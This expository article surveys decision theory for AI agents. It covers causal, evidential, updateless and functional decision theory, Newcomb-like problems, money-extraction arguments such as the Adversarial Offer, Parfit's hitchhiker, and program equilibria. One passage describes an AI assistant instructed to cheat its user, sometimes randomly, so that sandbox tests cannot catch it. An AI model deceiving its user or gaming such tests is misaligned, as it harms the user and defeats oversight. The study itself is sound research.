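# Catastrophic failure modes of a mistaken decision theory in a powerful agent

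## Decisions that depend on each other without causing each other

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what will follow from its options. A decision theory is a rule that ranks those options given the agent's beliefs and values. Philosophers have disputed the right rule since the late 1960s, but the dispute hardly matters in ordinary life because the rival rules nearly always rank the same option first. They rank different options first when other parties predict the agent, copy it, read its code or reason as it does. In those settings, an agent with accurate beliefs and good values can still choose badly because it follows the wrong rule. If the agent is also powerful, the error may do a lot of damage. The agent may hand its resources to whoever can predict it, give in to threats, bind itself to a ruinous plan, or give up resources in trades that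 bring nothing back.

Humans seldom meet an exact copy of themselves or a near-perfect predictor, but such meetings are less unusual for software. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) points out that other agents can duplicate or inspect an AI system's source code, and *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, 2019) observes that successful programs normally exist in many copies. These situations all involve acausal dependence, a link between two decisions in which neither causes the other.

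### Newcomb's problem

The standard example is Newcomb's problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Robert Nozick introduced it in 1969 and named it after William Newcomb, the physicist who first formulated it. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor with a record of 99% accuracy has already predicted the choice, and put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it predicted one-boxing. The agent's choice cannot change what is already in the box.

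| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under both standard decision theories, an agent picks the option with the highest expected value, calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. The theories differ over which probability to use.

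Causal decision theory (CDT): EV(a) = Σ P(o | do(a)) × U(o)

Evidential decision theory (EDT): EV(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here a is an action, o is a possible outcome and U(o) is the value of that outcome. P(o | a) is the probability of o given that the agent takes a, so it accounts for everything that a is evidence about. P(o | do(a)) is the probability of o if an outside intervention set the action to a, which would change only what a causes.

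For an evidential agent, taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

So it takes one box. A causal agent treats the contents of the opaque box as fixed. If q is its probability that the box is full, taking only that box is worth q × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth q × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever q is, so the causal agent does that. Oesterheld remarks that a consistent two-boxer still has to expect that she will probably leave with only $1,000.

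The disagreement arises even when the predictor is only slightly better than chance. With these sums, an evidential agent takes one box if the predictor is equally good at spotting both kinds of agent and is right more than 50.05% of the time.

### The twin prisoner's dilemma

In another case, an exact copy of the agent takes the predictor's place. The agent and its copy sit in separate rooms, and each must choose whether to cooperate or defect without communicating. Cooperating means giving up 1 point so that the other gains 2. If both cooperate, each gains 1 point. If both defect, each gets 0. If their choices differ, the defector gains 2 and the cooperator loses 1. Each cares only about its own score.

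Let q be the causal agent's probability that its twin cooperates. Cooperating is worth 2q − 1 and defecting is worth 2q, so defecting is worth one point more for every q. The twin reasons the same way, so both defect and get 0. An evidential agent treats its own choice as proof of the twin's choice, so it compares +1 for cooperating with 0 for defecting, and cooperates.

The case for cooperating is weaker when the copies are imperfect. If the other party makes the same choice with probability m, the evidential value of cooperating is 2m − 1 and that of defecting is 2 − 2m, so cooperating has the higher value only when m is above 75%. The threshold in Newcomb's problem is only 50.05%, because the sure $1,000 is tiny compared with the million. The payoffs therefore determine how much another party must resemble an agent before the agent should count on their choices matching.

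This kind of dependence comes from similar computations, not strange physics. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) compares it to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other, but anyone who reads the answer to 6288 + 1048 on one can be fairly sure what the other displays, because both compute the same function. Likewise, a twin runs the same decision computation as the agent, and a good predictor approximates it with an accurate model of the agent's reasoning.

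The usual complaint against EDT is that it also acts on correlations that don't come from something modeling the agent or running its reasoning. Suppose that a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. A simple evidential agent refuses to smoke because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion, even though abstaining does nothing to prevent cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that refined versions of EDT do smoke here, but those versions also take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

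### Choosing a policy in advance

A policy assigns an action to every observation the agent might make, and sometimes the best policy includes an action that looks bad when the time comes to take it. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) gives a clear example. A completely honest predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over $100 on tails. On tails, it asks for the $100. The agent learns of this arrangement only after the coin has landed tails.

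From a standpoint before the toss, the two policies compare as follows:

- Pay if asked: 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950
- Refuse if asked: $0

After the coin lands tails, paying costs the agent $100 and gains it nothing. Nesov also rules out the obvious ways that paying could still benefit the agent. The agent will never meet the predictor again, and it is to assume that the coin landed tails in practically every other world that might exist.

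Agents that follow CDT or EDT in the usual way first update, meaning that they revise their probabilities in the light of what they have observed, and then choose. By that time heads has dropped out of the calculation, so both kinds of agent refuse, as the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* also has it. Updateless decision theory (UDT) instead has the agent follow the policy that was best in expectation from a prior standpoint, whatever it has learned since:

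UDT: choose the policy π with the highest Σ P₀(o | π) × U(o)

P₀ is the agent's prior, its probabilities before the observation. An updateless agent still reacts to what it sees, since a policy can prescribe different actions for different observations. But it compares policies using P₀ even after the observation, so it pays the $100.

However, a policy chosen as best in advance is only as good as the prior used to choose it. A commenter on Nesov's post imagined a reverse predictor, which gives $10,000 to exactly those agents who would have refused to pay Nesov's predictor. If the agent expects to meet the reverse predictor with probability p and Nesov's with probability 1 − p, paying is worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and refusing is worth p × $10,000. Paying is therefore better only if p is below about 33%, and UDT doesn't specify the right value of p.

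Yudkowsky and Soares proposed functional decision theory (FDT), in which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever someone runs or predicts that procedure. It therefore cooperates with a twin, as an evidential agent does, and smokes, as a causal agent does. UDT specifies the standpoint from which an agent compares policies, while FDT specifies what the agent imagines changing when it compares them. In the version of FDT that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, the agent also chooses whole policies.

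### Decision theories that nobody stated

A system can follow a decision theory that neither it nor its makers ever stated, as long as its choices fit the theory. A program that takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem and defects against its copies in a prisoner's dilemma follows CDT in this sense, even if it writes that another theory is correct.

Oesterheld shows how scoring can introduce an implicit decision theory. He models reinforcement learning, in which a system is trained by reward, as an agent trying to maximise the score an overseer gives it. Two decision theories then shape the agent's behaviour, its own and the one the overseer uses to work out the score. In a Newcomb's problem with a 90% accurate predictor, the agent's own theory settles the choice if the overseer sees how much money the agent made and scores it on that. If the overseer sees only the choice and has to estimate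 the money, the overseer's theory settles it. An overseer who uses evidential decision theory for the estimate will score one-boxing at $900,000 and two-boxing at $101,000. Because the choice causes the score, even an agent that follows causal decision theory will take one box.

Learning can also produce an implicit theory without an overseer reasoning about the case. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) studied learners that estimate the value of each action from experience and increasingly choose the action with the higher estimate. In their small version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box holds 10 or nothing, the transparent box holds 5, and the predictor bases its prediction on the learner's policy. Always taking one box earns 10 a round, and always taking both earns 5. But under any given policy, rounds in which the learner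 takes both boxes pay 5 more on average than rounds in which it takes one. The learner picks up that difference without anyone programming causal reasoning into it. Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner keeps trying both actions and settles at all, it can settle only on taking both boxes. The theorem concerns idealised learners in the long run, and how far training shifts the dispositions of actual language models is an empirical question.

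### What "mistaken" can mean

People call decision theories mistaken for different reasons. One is that an agent can follow its theory at each step and foreseeably end up with less of what it values than if it had not taken part. For example, someone might buy a set of bets that together lose money however events turn out. We can recognize this mistake without appealing to a rival theory.

An agent may also do worse than the best policy it could have chosen in advance. Two-boxers do, as do twins who defect and agents who refuse the $100. This differs from losing by one's own standards. An agent who refuses the $100, for example, gives up nothing that she could still have had at the moment of choice.

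An agent may also do something that it or its makers would reject on reflection, even if the action follows the best advance policy. For example, an agent that hands over $100 for no return may be following a policy with an expected value of $4,950, but its makers may still be appalled. Wolfgang Schwarz, a decision theorist, calls FDT's recommendations "insane" in a blackmail case, in the twin dilemma, and in a Newcomb's problem where the agent can see into both boxes.

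Causal decision theorists accept that one-boxers end up richer, but deny that falling short of the best advance policy shows irrationality. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out their view, Newcomb's problem is an unusual case that rewards irrationality, and a one-boxer who gets the million would still have done better by taking both boxes. They can also hold that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before facing the problem, even though the act of one-boxing is irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor responds only to the act it foresees, not to the reasoning behind it, so any agent can get the million by predictably taking one box. They add that a causal agent would bind itself to one-boxing before the prediction, but would see no point in binding itself to give up smoking in the lesion case. That difference would be hard to explain if the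 two problems were alike in every way that matters for choice.

Philosophers disagree about whether to take one box or two. In the *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, 39% of the philosophers in the main sample favoured two boxes and 31% one box. Among the 48 decision theorists, 73% favoured two boxes, the choice that leaves the agent poorer, and 21% favoured one.

Much of this dispute is about the word "rational". Both camps agree on how much money one-boxers and two-boxers will end up with, and they largely agree that an agent able to choose its disposition before the prediction is made should choose to be a one-boxer. The makers of an artificial agent can often choose its disposition that early. Oesterheld notes that the right theory for us to follow may therefore differ from the one we should build into a machine, since CDT and EDT both recommend self-modification into something slightly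 different.

### From mistake to catastrophe

Whether any of these mistakes is catastrophic depends on how much is at stake and whether the loss is permanent. In Newcomb's problem, the causal agent misses out on a fortune but can reconsider its decision theory afterwards. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a case from Derek Parfit in which the mistake is fatal. A traveller is dying in the desert, and a driver who detects lies with 99% accuracy offers a lift in return for $1,000 on arrival. Causal and evidential agents can both foresee that, once safe in the city, they would have no reason to pay. They therefore cannot sincerely promise the money, and the driver leaves them to die, with no chance to adopt a better decision theory.

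Stake and permanence can also vary separately. Suppose an agent loses 1% of its resources at every meeting with a predictor. If it corrects its rule after ten meetings, it keeps about 90% of what it had. If it never does, it has about 37% left after a hundred. An agent that signs everything away in one irrevocable deal has nothing left, however soon it sees the error. The loss itself can be permanent, or the agent can be unable to change the rule that produces the losses. In the second case, even small stakes eventually ruin it.

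## How a predictor takes money from a causal agent

A causal agent gets less from Newcomb's problem than it could have, but it still gains $1,000. Nobody profits at its expense, and it would never pay more than $1,000 to play, because it foresees that the opaque box will be empty. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, looked for a worse case, in which a causal agent could walk away without losing anything but instead hands money to another party. Such a case matters more in practice, because it gives other parties a reason to seek out causal agents.

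### The Adversarial Offer

A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what the buyer would do and put $3 in each box it expected the buyer not to buy. Buyer and seller agree that the prediction is 75% likely to be right, and the buyer has no source of randomness that the seller can't predict.

Whichever box the buyer takes, there is only a 25% chance that the seller filled it. The box is worth 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 on average, so a buyer who pays $1 for it loses $0.25 on average. An evidential agent calculates this and doesn't buy.

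A causal agent does a different sum, because it doesn't treat its own coming choice as evidence of what the boxes hold. Let p₁ and p₂ be its probabilities that the seller predicted a purchase of box 1 or box 2, and p₀ its probability that the seller predicted no purchase. Then:

- Box 1 is full with probability p₀ + p₂
- Box 2 is full with probability p₀ + p₁

Since p₀, p₁ and p₂ add up to 1, these two probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, so they can't both be below one half. At least one box therefore looks worth $1.50 or more. The agent buys it for $1 and expects a profit of at least $0.50.

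Suppose the agent thinks there is an 80% chance that the seller predicted box 1 and a 20% chance that it predicted box 2. The agent then values box 2 at $2.40. After paying, however, the agent can treat the purchase as evidence about the prediction, as any onlooker would, and the box is worth $0.75 again. The agent can foresee this regret but buys anyway. Yudkowsky and Soares find the same fault in Death in Damascus, an older problem in which a man chooses between two cities and Death waits in the one it predicted he would choose. A causal agent who expects to stay in Damascus wants to go to Aleppo, as though Death could predict all of his behaviour except this last decision.

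The seller doesn't have to predict very well. A causal agent always takes one of the two boxes, so even a random guess is right half the time. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that a seller that is right with probability ½ + ε can profit by replacing the $3 with any sum between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε). At 55% accuracy, for example, it could use $2.10. The causal agent values at least one box at $1.05 or more, but the box it takes is really worth 0.45 × $2.10, or about $0.95.

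Most people are probably predictable to this extent. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that reportedly won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds. If the buyer is a deterministic program and the seller has its source code, the seller can predict it perfectly, so the buyer loses the whole dollar every time.

### A certain loss

A defender of CDT can reply that the $0.25 is only an expected loss, and that the two camps disagree about how to calculate expectations in the first place. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore add an earlier decision:

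1. On Sunday, the seller predicts what the buyer will do on Tuesday.
2. On Monday, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale if the buyer pays $0.20.
3. On Tuesday, unless the buyer has paid, the seller makes the Adversarial Offer as before.

On Monday, the causal agent knows that it will buy a box on Tuesday, though it may not know which one. It thinks about that purchase as it would about anybody else's, so it expects to lose $0.25. It pays $0.20 to avoid this, even though it could have refused both offers and kept all its money. Philosophers use the term "Dutch book" for a set of deals that guarantees a loss, and "diachronic Dutch book" if the deals come at different times.

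The argument also assumes that the buyer knows all the rules on Monday, expects to follow CDT on Tuesday, and can't commit itself on Monday to buying nothing. The seller doesn't need to predict Monday's choice. The buyer doesn't need to follow CDT on Monday either, since an evidential agent that expected to follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay. The mistake is therefore Tuesday's purchase, and Monday's payment is a sensible response to expecting it.

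The agent's loss across the two days depends heavily on the assumption about commitment. If on Tuesday the agent carries out whatever policy it would have committed to on Monday, it refuses both offers and loses nothing. But this change makes no difference if the Adversarial Offer comes alone, with no earlier decision on Monday. Oesterheld and Conitzer add that such an agent's choice in Newcomb's problem could depend on whether it had made some trivial decision, such as whether to eat a peppermint, before the predictor observed it.

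Causal decision theorists can also point out that an agent's plans often conflict over time. In Newcomb's problem, a causal agent's plans before the prediction conflict with its plans after it, and an evidential agent has the same trouble if both boxes are transparent. Oesterheld and Conitzer find those conflicts easier to excuse, because the causal agent loses its causal influence over the prediction in between, and the evidential agent sees what the boxes contain. Nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday. The two concede that more work is needed on what to conclude from cases with several decisions, but the argument from the single offer doesn't depend on such cases.

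*Dutch-Booking CDT*, an earlier argument that its author has since replaced with a revised version, derives a guaranteed loss in a different way. In Death in Damascus, a causal agent that is equally likely to choose either city gives itself a 50% chance of escape. While choosing, it can pay 1 unit for a side bet that returns 3 if it survives, so it expects to gain 0.5. Right after choosing, it sees no chance of survival and sells the bet for 0.5. It therefore loses 0.5 units whether it lives or dies.

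### Betting on the Past

The philosopher Arif Ahmed devised a case that needs no predictor at all, Betting on the Past. In the version that Kment gives in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, an agent must either raise its arm or keep it down. It is certain that yesterday's state of the world and the laws of nature together determine which it will do. Each action counts as accepting a bet on what they determine:

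| | The past determines "arm down" | The past determines "arm up" |
|---|---|---|
| Agent raises its arm | +$10 | −$1 |
| Agent keeps it down | +$1 | −$10 |

Let q be the agent's probability that the past determines "arm down". A causal agent treats q as fixed, because it can't affect the past:

- Raise: 10q − (1 − q) = 11q − 1
- Keep down: q − 10(1 − q) = 11q − 10

Raising the arm is better by $9 whatever q is, so the causal agent raises it. But if the agent raises its arm, the past must have determined that it would, so it loses $1. Keeping the arm down would have earned $1 for certain. The causal agent's expected-value calculation gives weight to two outcomes, +$10 and −$10, that the agent knows can never happen.

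*Causal Decision Theory is false* states that the agent must believe both that it is free to take either bet and that earlier causes already determined which one it takes. Some people will reject that combination of beliefs, and therefore the case. The assumption is easier to grant for a deterministic program. The bet could be about what the program's code will output from its inputs, so the program wouldn't need any beliefs about the physics of the universe. Whoever offers the bet would only need to know that the program follows CDT, and wouldn't have to predict anything.

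Several defenders of CDT blame the theory of counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened if the agent had acted otherwise. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* objects to the standard account, under which the laws of nature would then have been different. A commentary on Ahmed's book, *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, considers the view that the past would have been different instead. A causal agent that accepts this view keeps its arm down. Kment responds by rewording the bet to refer to the actual state of the world yesterday, and an agent following the revised theory again raises its arm.

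Under Kment's own proposal, the agent reasons evidentially on the assumption that facts outside its influence determine its choice, and causally on the assumption that they don't. It then averages the results, weighted by how likely it finds each assumption. This gives the right answer in Betting on the Past, but Kment doesn't claim that it deals with the other counterexamples to CDT.

### Randomising

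If a buyer in the Adversarial Offer tosses a coin that the seller can't predict, and takes box 1 on heads and box 2 on tails, it finds $3 half the time and gains $0.50 on average.

However, CDT never gives the buyer a reason to prefer tossing the coin. It values the toss at the average of the two boxes, so the toss can tie with the better box but never beat it. An agent that breaks ties alphabetically still follows CDT and still loses. If the coin costs a cent, no causal agent will use it. Ahmed built another counterexample, Dicing with Death, around a randomising device that costs money. Lu's *On Dicing with Death* defends CDT by critically examining both the device and Death's powers of prediction.

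The seller can also leave both boxes empty whenever it predicts that the buyer will toss a coin. A causal agent that expects to toss may then buy nothing, which is the right choice. But if the seller can see the toss and removes the money afterward, tossing causes a loss, so the causal agent avoids it and picks a box in a predictable way. Oesterheld and Conitzer see no reason to think that noticing a coin toss is harder than predicting a choice.

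### Deliberating until beliefs settle

Some causal decision theorists hold that an agent should take account of what it learns from its own deliberation. If it notices that it is leaning towards box 1, it should conclude that the seller probably foresaw this, which makes box 2 look better. Once it leans towards box 2, the same reasoning makes box 1 look better. In the Adversarial Offer, this process can stop only when the agent thinks it is equally likely to take either box.

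But each box then looks worth $1.50, so the agent still buys one. It gains $0.50 on average if its final pick is truly random, as with the coin, but loses money as before if the seller can predict the pick. A commenter on *Dutch-Booking CDT* suggested that a causal agent in such a case might never stop deliberating.

In Betting on the Past, deliberation doesn't change the agent's choice, because raising the arm is better by $9 for every value of q. The agent becomes certain that it will raise its arm and lose $1, but still prefers this to keeping the arm down, which it thinks would lose it $10.

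*Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (Fusco 2023) answers a related dilemma from Adam Elga. Elga argues that an agent can't use the same initial beliefs both to bet sensibly on a deterministic theory of nature and to take two boxes in a Newcomb problem built on that theory. Fusco replies that an agent's beliefs about its own act shift during deliberation, so it needn't evaluate both problems from the same beliefs. If this reply works, it shows that the two choices are consistent, but it doesn't stop a seller from profiting.

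### Refusing to bet with predictors

To refuse to deal with anyone who might be predicting it, a causal agent would need a rule that overrides CDT. Declining is already an option in the Adversarial Offer, and a causal agent ranks it below buying. The agent would also have to recognise predictors when it meets them. Such a rule wouldn't help in Betting on the Past, where there is no predictor.

Oesterheld and Conitzer discuss a more principled way to refuse. The buyer could consider a range of probabilities instead of a single one for each box, including some on which box 1 is probably empty and some on which box 2 is, and judge each option by its worst case. Neither box then looks worth $1, so it buys nothing. It still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. This seems to be one of the better fixes for someone who wants to keep two-boxing. The drawback is that the agent will sometimes turn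 down both of two opposite bets, even though any single assignment of probabilities would make at least one of them look worth taking.

Another response is that CDT was never meant for such cases, so testing it on them is unfair. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that we would still want a decision theory that works for predictable agents, including AI systems whose behaviour a program determines. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) leaves open whether the Adversarial Offer could really arise. It's hard to see what would rule it out when the seller can run the buyer's code.

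### Treating oneself as possibly simulated

If a predictor works by simulating the agent, an agent looking at two boxes can't be sure it is the real one. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, study how far this doubt can repair CDT. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem a CDT agent gives itself a 50% chance of being the simulation. If it is, taking one box causes the predictor to put in the million. If it isn't, taking one box costs $1,000. The agent therefore takes one box, because doing so is better on average by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

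With a less accurate predictor, the agent has to work out how likely it is to be a simulation. A 75% accurate predictor might toss a coin, fill the box at random on heads, and simulate the agent on tails. On average, one in three instances of the agent is then a simulation. If the agent assigns a one-third probability to being a simulation, one-boxing still has an expected payoff about $332,667 higher than two-boxing.

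Cooper and colleagues extend this to predictors, twins and anything else whose behaviour depends on the agent's policy. They prove that if the dependence is smooth (differentiable), CDT can accept the best advance policy, given suitable beliefs about which instance the agent is. An agent with those beliefs that expects to follow this policy sees no causal gain in departing from it. If the dependence is continuous but not smooth, the agent can approximate it with a series of simulation models, and some acceptable policies in those models approach the best one.

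However, other policies may be acceptable too. In one of the paper's examples, a more complicated twin dilemma with randomising agents, three policies pass the test. The best is to cooperate about 88% of the time, which is worth about 2.19 points. Never cooperating is worth 2.08. The third, cooperating about 36% of the time, is worth about 1.68 and is the worst policy of all, but an agent that expected to follow it would see no reason to change.

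The repair also requires the agent and its simulation to randomise independently. Consider an Adversarial Offer in which the seller runs one simulation of the buyer, and puts $3 in a random box if the simulation buys nothing. If buyer and simulation can each toss their own coin, the best policy is to pick a box at random, and the repaired CDT agrees. If they can't randomise independently, the best policy is to buy nothing. But an agent that expects to buy nothing now reasons as follows:

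- If it is the simulation, its choice makes no difference, because the real buyer won't buy.
- If it is the real buyer, the simulation bought nothing, so each box has a 50% chance of containing $3 and is worth $1.50.

So it buys a box. The repair therefore fails for deterministic programs, which are the easiest buyers to exploit.

Cooper and colleagues also prove that the approach can't always work if the dependence has sudden jumps, as it might if a predictor read the agent's code and reacted only when some probability was exactly 1. In at least one such problem, a CDT agent would reject the best advance policy whatever reasonable beliefs it held about which instance it is. "Reasonable" here means that the agent gives some probability to being any exact copy of itself that might exist, thinks that its choice affects what that copy does, and gives no probability to situations that never occur.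 An agent that takes seriously the idea that it is simulated may also be easier to coerce with simulations.

### When a small loss becomes a large one

A loss of $0.25 is small, but the same argument works at any scale for an agent that values each extra dollar equally. Suppose a box costs a tenth of whatever the agent owns, and a full box holds three times its price. Each purchase costs the agent 2.5% of its resources on average, and after a hundred purchases it has, on average, about 8% of its original resources left. If the price is everything the agent owns, it still expects a profit of at least 50%, so it buys, and 75% of the time it is left with nothing. A more cautious agent would refuse that last deal but might accept many smaller ones. The seller's wealth also limits how large the offers can be, since the buyer must believe that the seller could afford to fill the boxes.

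A causal agent may keep playing even after it notices that it keeps losing. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes one that goes on playing an unwinnable game against a predictor that has its source code, despite losing every round. In the Adversarial Offer, a run of losses needn't change the agent's mind, because it knew from the start that the seller predicts correctly 75% of the time. Whatever it learns about the seller's habits, at least one box will always look worth $1.50.

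Noticing does help if the agent can change its decision rule before the next prediction. The change would affect how the seller fills the next boxes, so even a causal agent has a reason to make it. The agent would then lose money only on predictions the seller had already made. If the agent can't change its rule, noticing may only lead it to pay the $0.20 each time to avoid the game.

It's also unclear whether a highly capable system would have this weakness. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, doubts that the work developers and competitors put into making systems capable would remove every exploitable weakness. Bales sets aside the dispute between CDT and EDT and discusses agents that violate the axioms of expected utility theory, for example by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, but much of the reasoning applies here too. A weakness does no harm until someone exploits it,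 and that person has to know about it, want to use it and have the means. Removing it takes effort and computation that could go to something else. Company boards, for instance, often decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences, yet they survive in competitive markets. Bales concludes that we should expect pressure against exploitable behaviour mainly in situations that a system is likely to meet, and most of all where exploitation is a serious risk.

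On this view, an agent that never meets a competent predictor loses little by following CDT. But it may still have the flaw when it first meets one, because nothing in its development gave anyone a reason to remove it. Satisfying the axioms wouldn't protect it, since the buyer in the Adversarial Offer always maximises expected utility as CDT calculates it. Bales also notes that some forms of exploitation might become more likely if an adversary gained access to an AI system's source code.

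## What an agent loses when others can read its decision rule

An agent can also lose when people who might have dealt with it work out what it would do and go elsewhere without making an offer. The agent may never learn what it missed, whereas a buyer who takes the Adversarial Offer can look into the empty box and count the loss. This can happen without an adversary, since the other party would often have liked to make the deal.

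### Parfit's hitchhiker

The standard case is Parfit's traveller in the desert, who gets a lift only if a driver with a 99% accurate eye for lies believes the promise to pay $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares put the cost of being left to die at $1,000,000. Suppose every traveller promises to pay, and the driver judges honest and dishonest promises equally well. The average losses are then:

- Traveller who will pay: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990
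- Traveller who won't pay: 0.01 × $0 + 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

With these stakes, the payer does better as long as the driver is right more than about 50.03% of the time.

Neither a causal nor an evidential agent pays once it reaches the city. The evidential agent leaves the $1,000 behind in the original Newcomb's problem because doing so is good evidence that the closed box contains $1 million. In the city it already knows that it is safe, so paying gives it no further good news. An agent that follows UDT, or the version of FDT that chooses whole policies, pays.

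Yudkowsky and Soares show that the hitchhiker's case has the same structure as Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. In that problem, the predictor fills the large box only if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind when it sees both boxes full. An evidential agent would pay up to $979,000 for a blindfold before playing, because it would take one box and expect $990,000 with the blindfold, but take both and expect $11,000 without it. A blindfold wouldn't help the hitchhiker, who would almost certainly notice arriving in the city.

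Being readable can also help an agent. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) describes a trust game of which the hitchhiker is a variant. Alice is considering letting an AI assistant from a company called Bobble manage her $100,000 in savings. If the assistant is honest, Alice and Bobble gain $25,000 each. But Bobble may have told it to take the whole $150,000, so Alice walks away. Bobble then lets her pay $7,000 to test the assistant's behavior in a sandbox. Walking away remains an equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy, but there is now a better one. Alice runs the test five times in six and otherwise trusts blindly, Bobble cheats 7% of the time, and on average Alice gains $16,250 and Bobble $25,000.

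Bobble can reason causally throughout because it instructs the assistant before Alice tests it, whereas the traveller decides only after the driver has acted. The test also has to reveal what the assistant will actually do. Learning only the probabilities of its actions adds no equilibrium that is better for both sides in a simple trust game, according to *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024). For example, Bobble could have the assistant cheat at random 20% of the time. Alice would then gain nothing on average from trusting it, and would have no reason to pay for the test.

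### Programs that read each other

In a program game, each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the others' source code and outputs an action. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium in 2004, meaning a set of programs where no player could do better by submitting a different one while the others kept theirs.

In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 2. A program called CliqueBot cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. Two CliqueBots score 1 point each. If one player submits a different program, CliqueBot defects and that player scores at most 0, so neither player has a reason to switch. Even a causal agent can have a reason to submit CliqueBot, because the code it submits causes the other program's move.

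*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) restates Tennenholtz's result that programs can sustain any payoffs the players could reach by choosing their strategies independently, as long as each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others could force on it. Mutual defection is therefore still an equilibrium, so readable code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

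CliqueBot is fragile, however, because if two groups write slightly different versions, the versions defect on each other. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of one program written in C++ and another in Python. Both players wanted to cooperate, but each loses a point because of a difference unrelated to how their programs would behave.

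*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies a sturdier program called DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". DUPOC cooperates if it finds a proof, up to a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise it defects. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit DUPOC.

It is less obvious what two DUPOCs do when they meet, since each waits for a proof about the other. Critch and colleagues put the question to about 100 computer science students and faculty, and around 95% guessed that the search would fail and both would defect. In fact both cooperate if the length limit is high enough. The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in logic. If a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement. Roughly, the argument runs:

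1. Construct a sentence that means "If the programs verify this sentence, they will both cooperate."
2. Programs that verified this sentence could go on to verify that both will cooperate.
3. Their code makes them cooperate once they have verified that. The sentence is therefore true.
4. Steps 1 to 3 amount to a proof of the sentence. The programs can find this proof, so they cooperate.

DUPOC also cooperates with many programs written differently from itself, but only if it can prove that they will cooperate. If a program's code is too tangled for such a proof, DUPOC may defect against it even though the program would have cooperated. Cooper and colleagues add that it may be impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network.

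Simulation avoids this problem. Cooper and colleagues describe an earlier program of Oesterheld's that cooperates with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies its move. When two such programs play each other, they start a chain of nested simulations that has probability ε of ending at each level. If ε is 5%, the chain is 20 programs long on average. The last program cooperates, and all the others copy it. Against this program, always defecting earns 0.1 points on average, while cooperating earns 1 point. With three players, each simulation can set off two more, and the process may never stop. Cooper and colleagues fix this by giving all the programs the same random numbers. They also prove that without shared randomness, simulation can't reach every equilibrium in Tennenholtz's result.

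*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) recounts that the top programs in a 2013 tournament ignored their opponents' code because analysing it was so unreliable. Language models read code more reliably. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with class names hidden and 84% with all names scrambled. It is harder to predict a program that is also reading the predictor's code. But in a case like the hitchhiker's, an agent with a bad disposition would lose a lot even if the predictor were much less accurate than o4-mini.

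### When reading makes matters worse

Critch and colleagues also study DUPOC's mirror image, CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection"), which defects only if it finds a proof that the other program will defect against it. If two CUPODs can't read each other, neither can prove that the other will defect, so they cooperate and get 1 point each. If they can read each other and search for long enough, they both defect and get 0. Löb's theorem applies here too, because a proof that they will defect would make them defect. With a very low limit on proof length, they would miss the proof and cooperate, so more thorough reasoners do worse.

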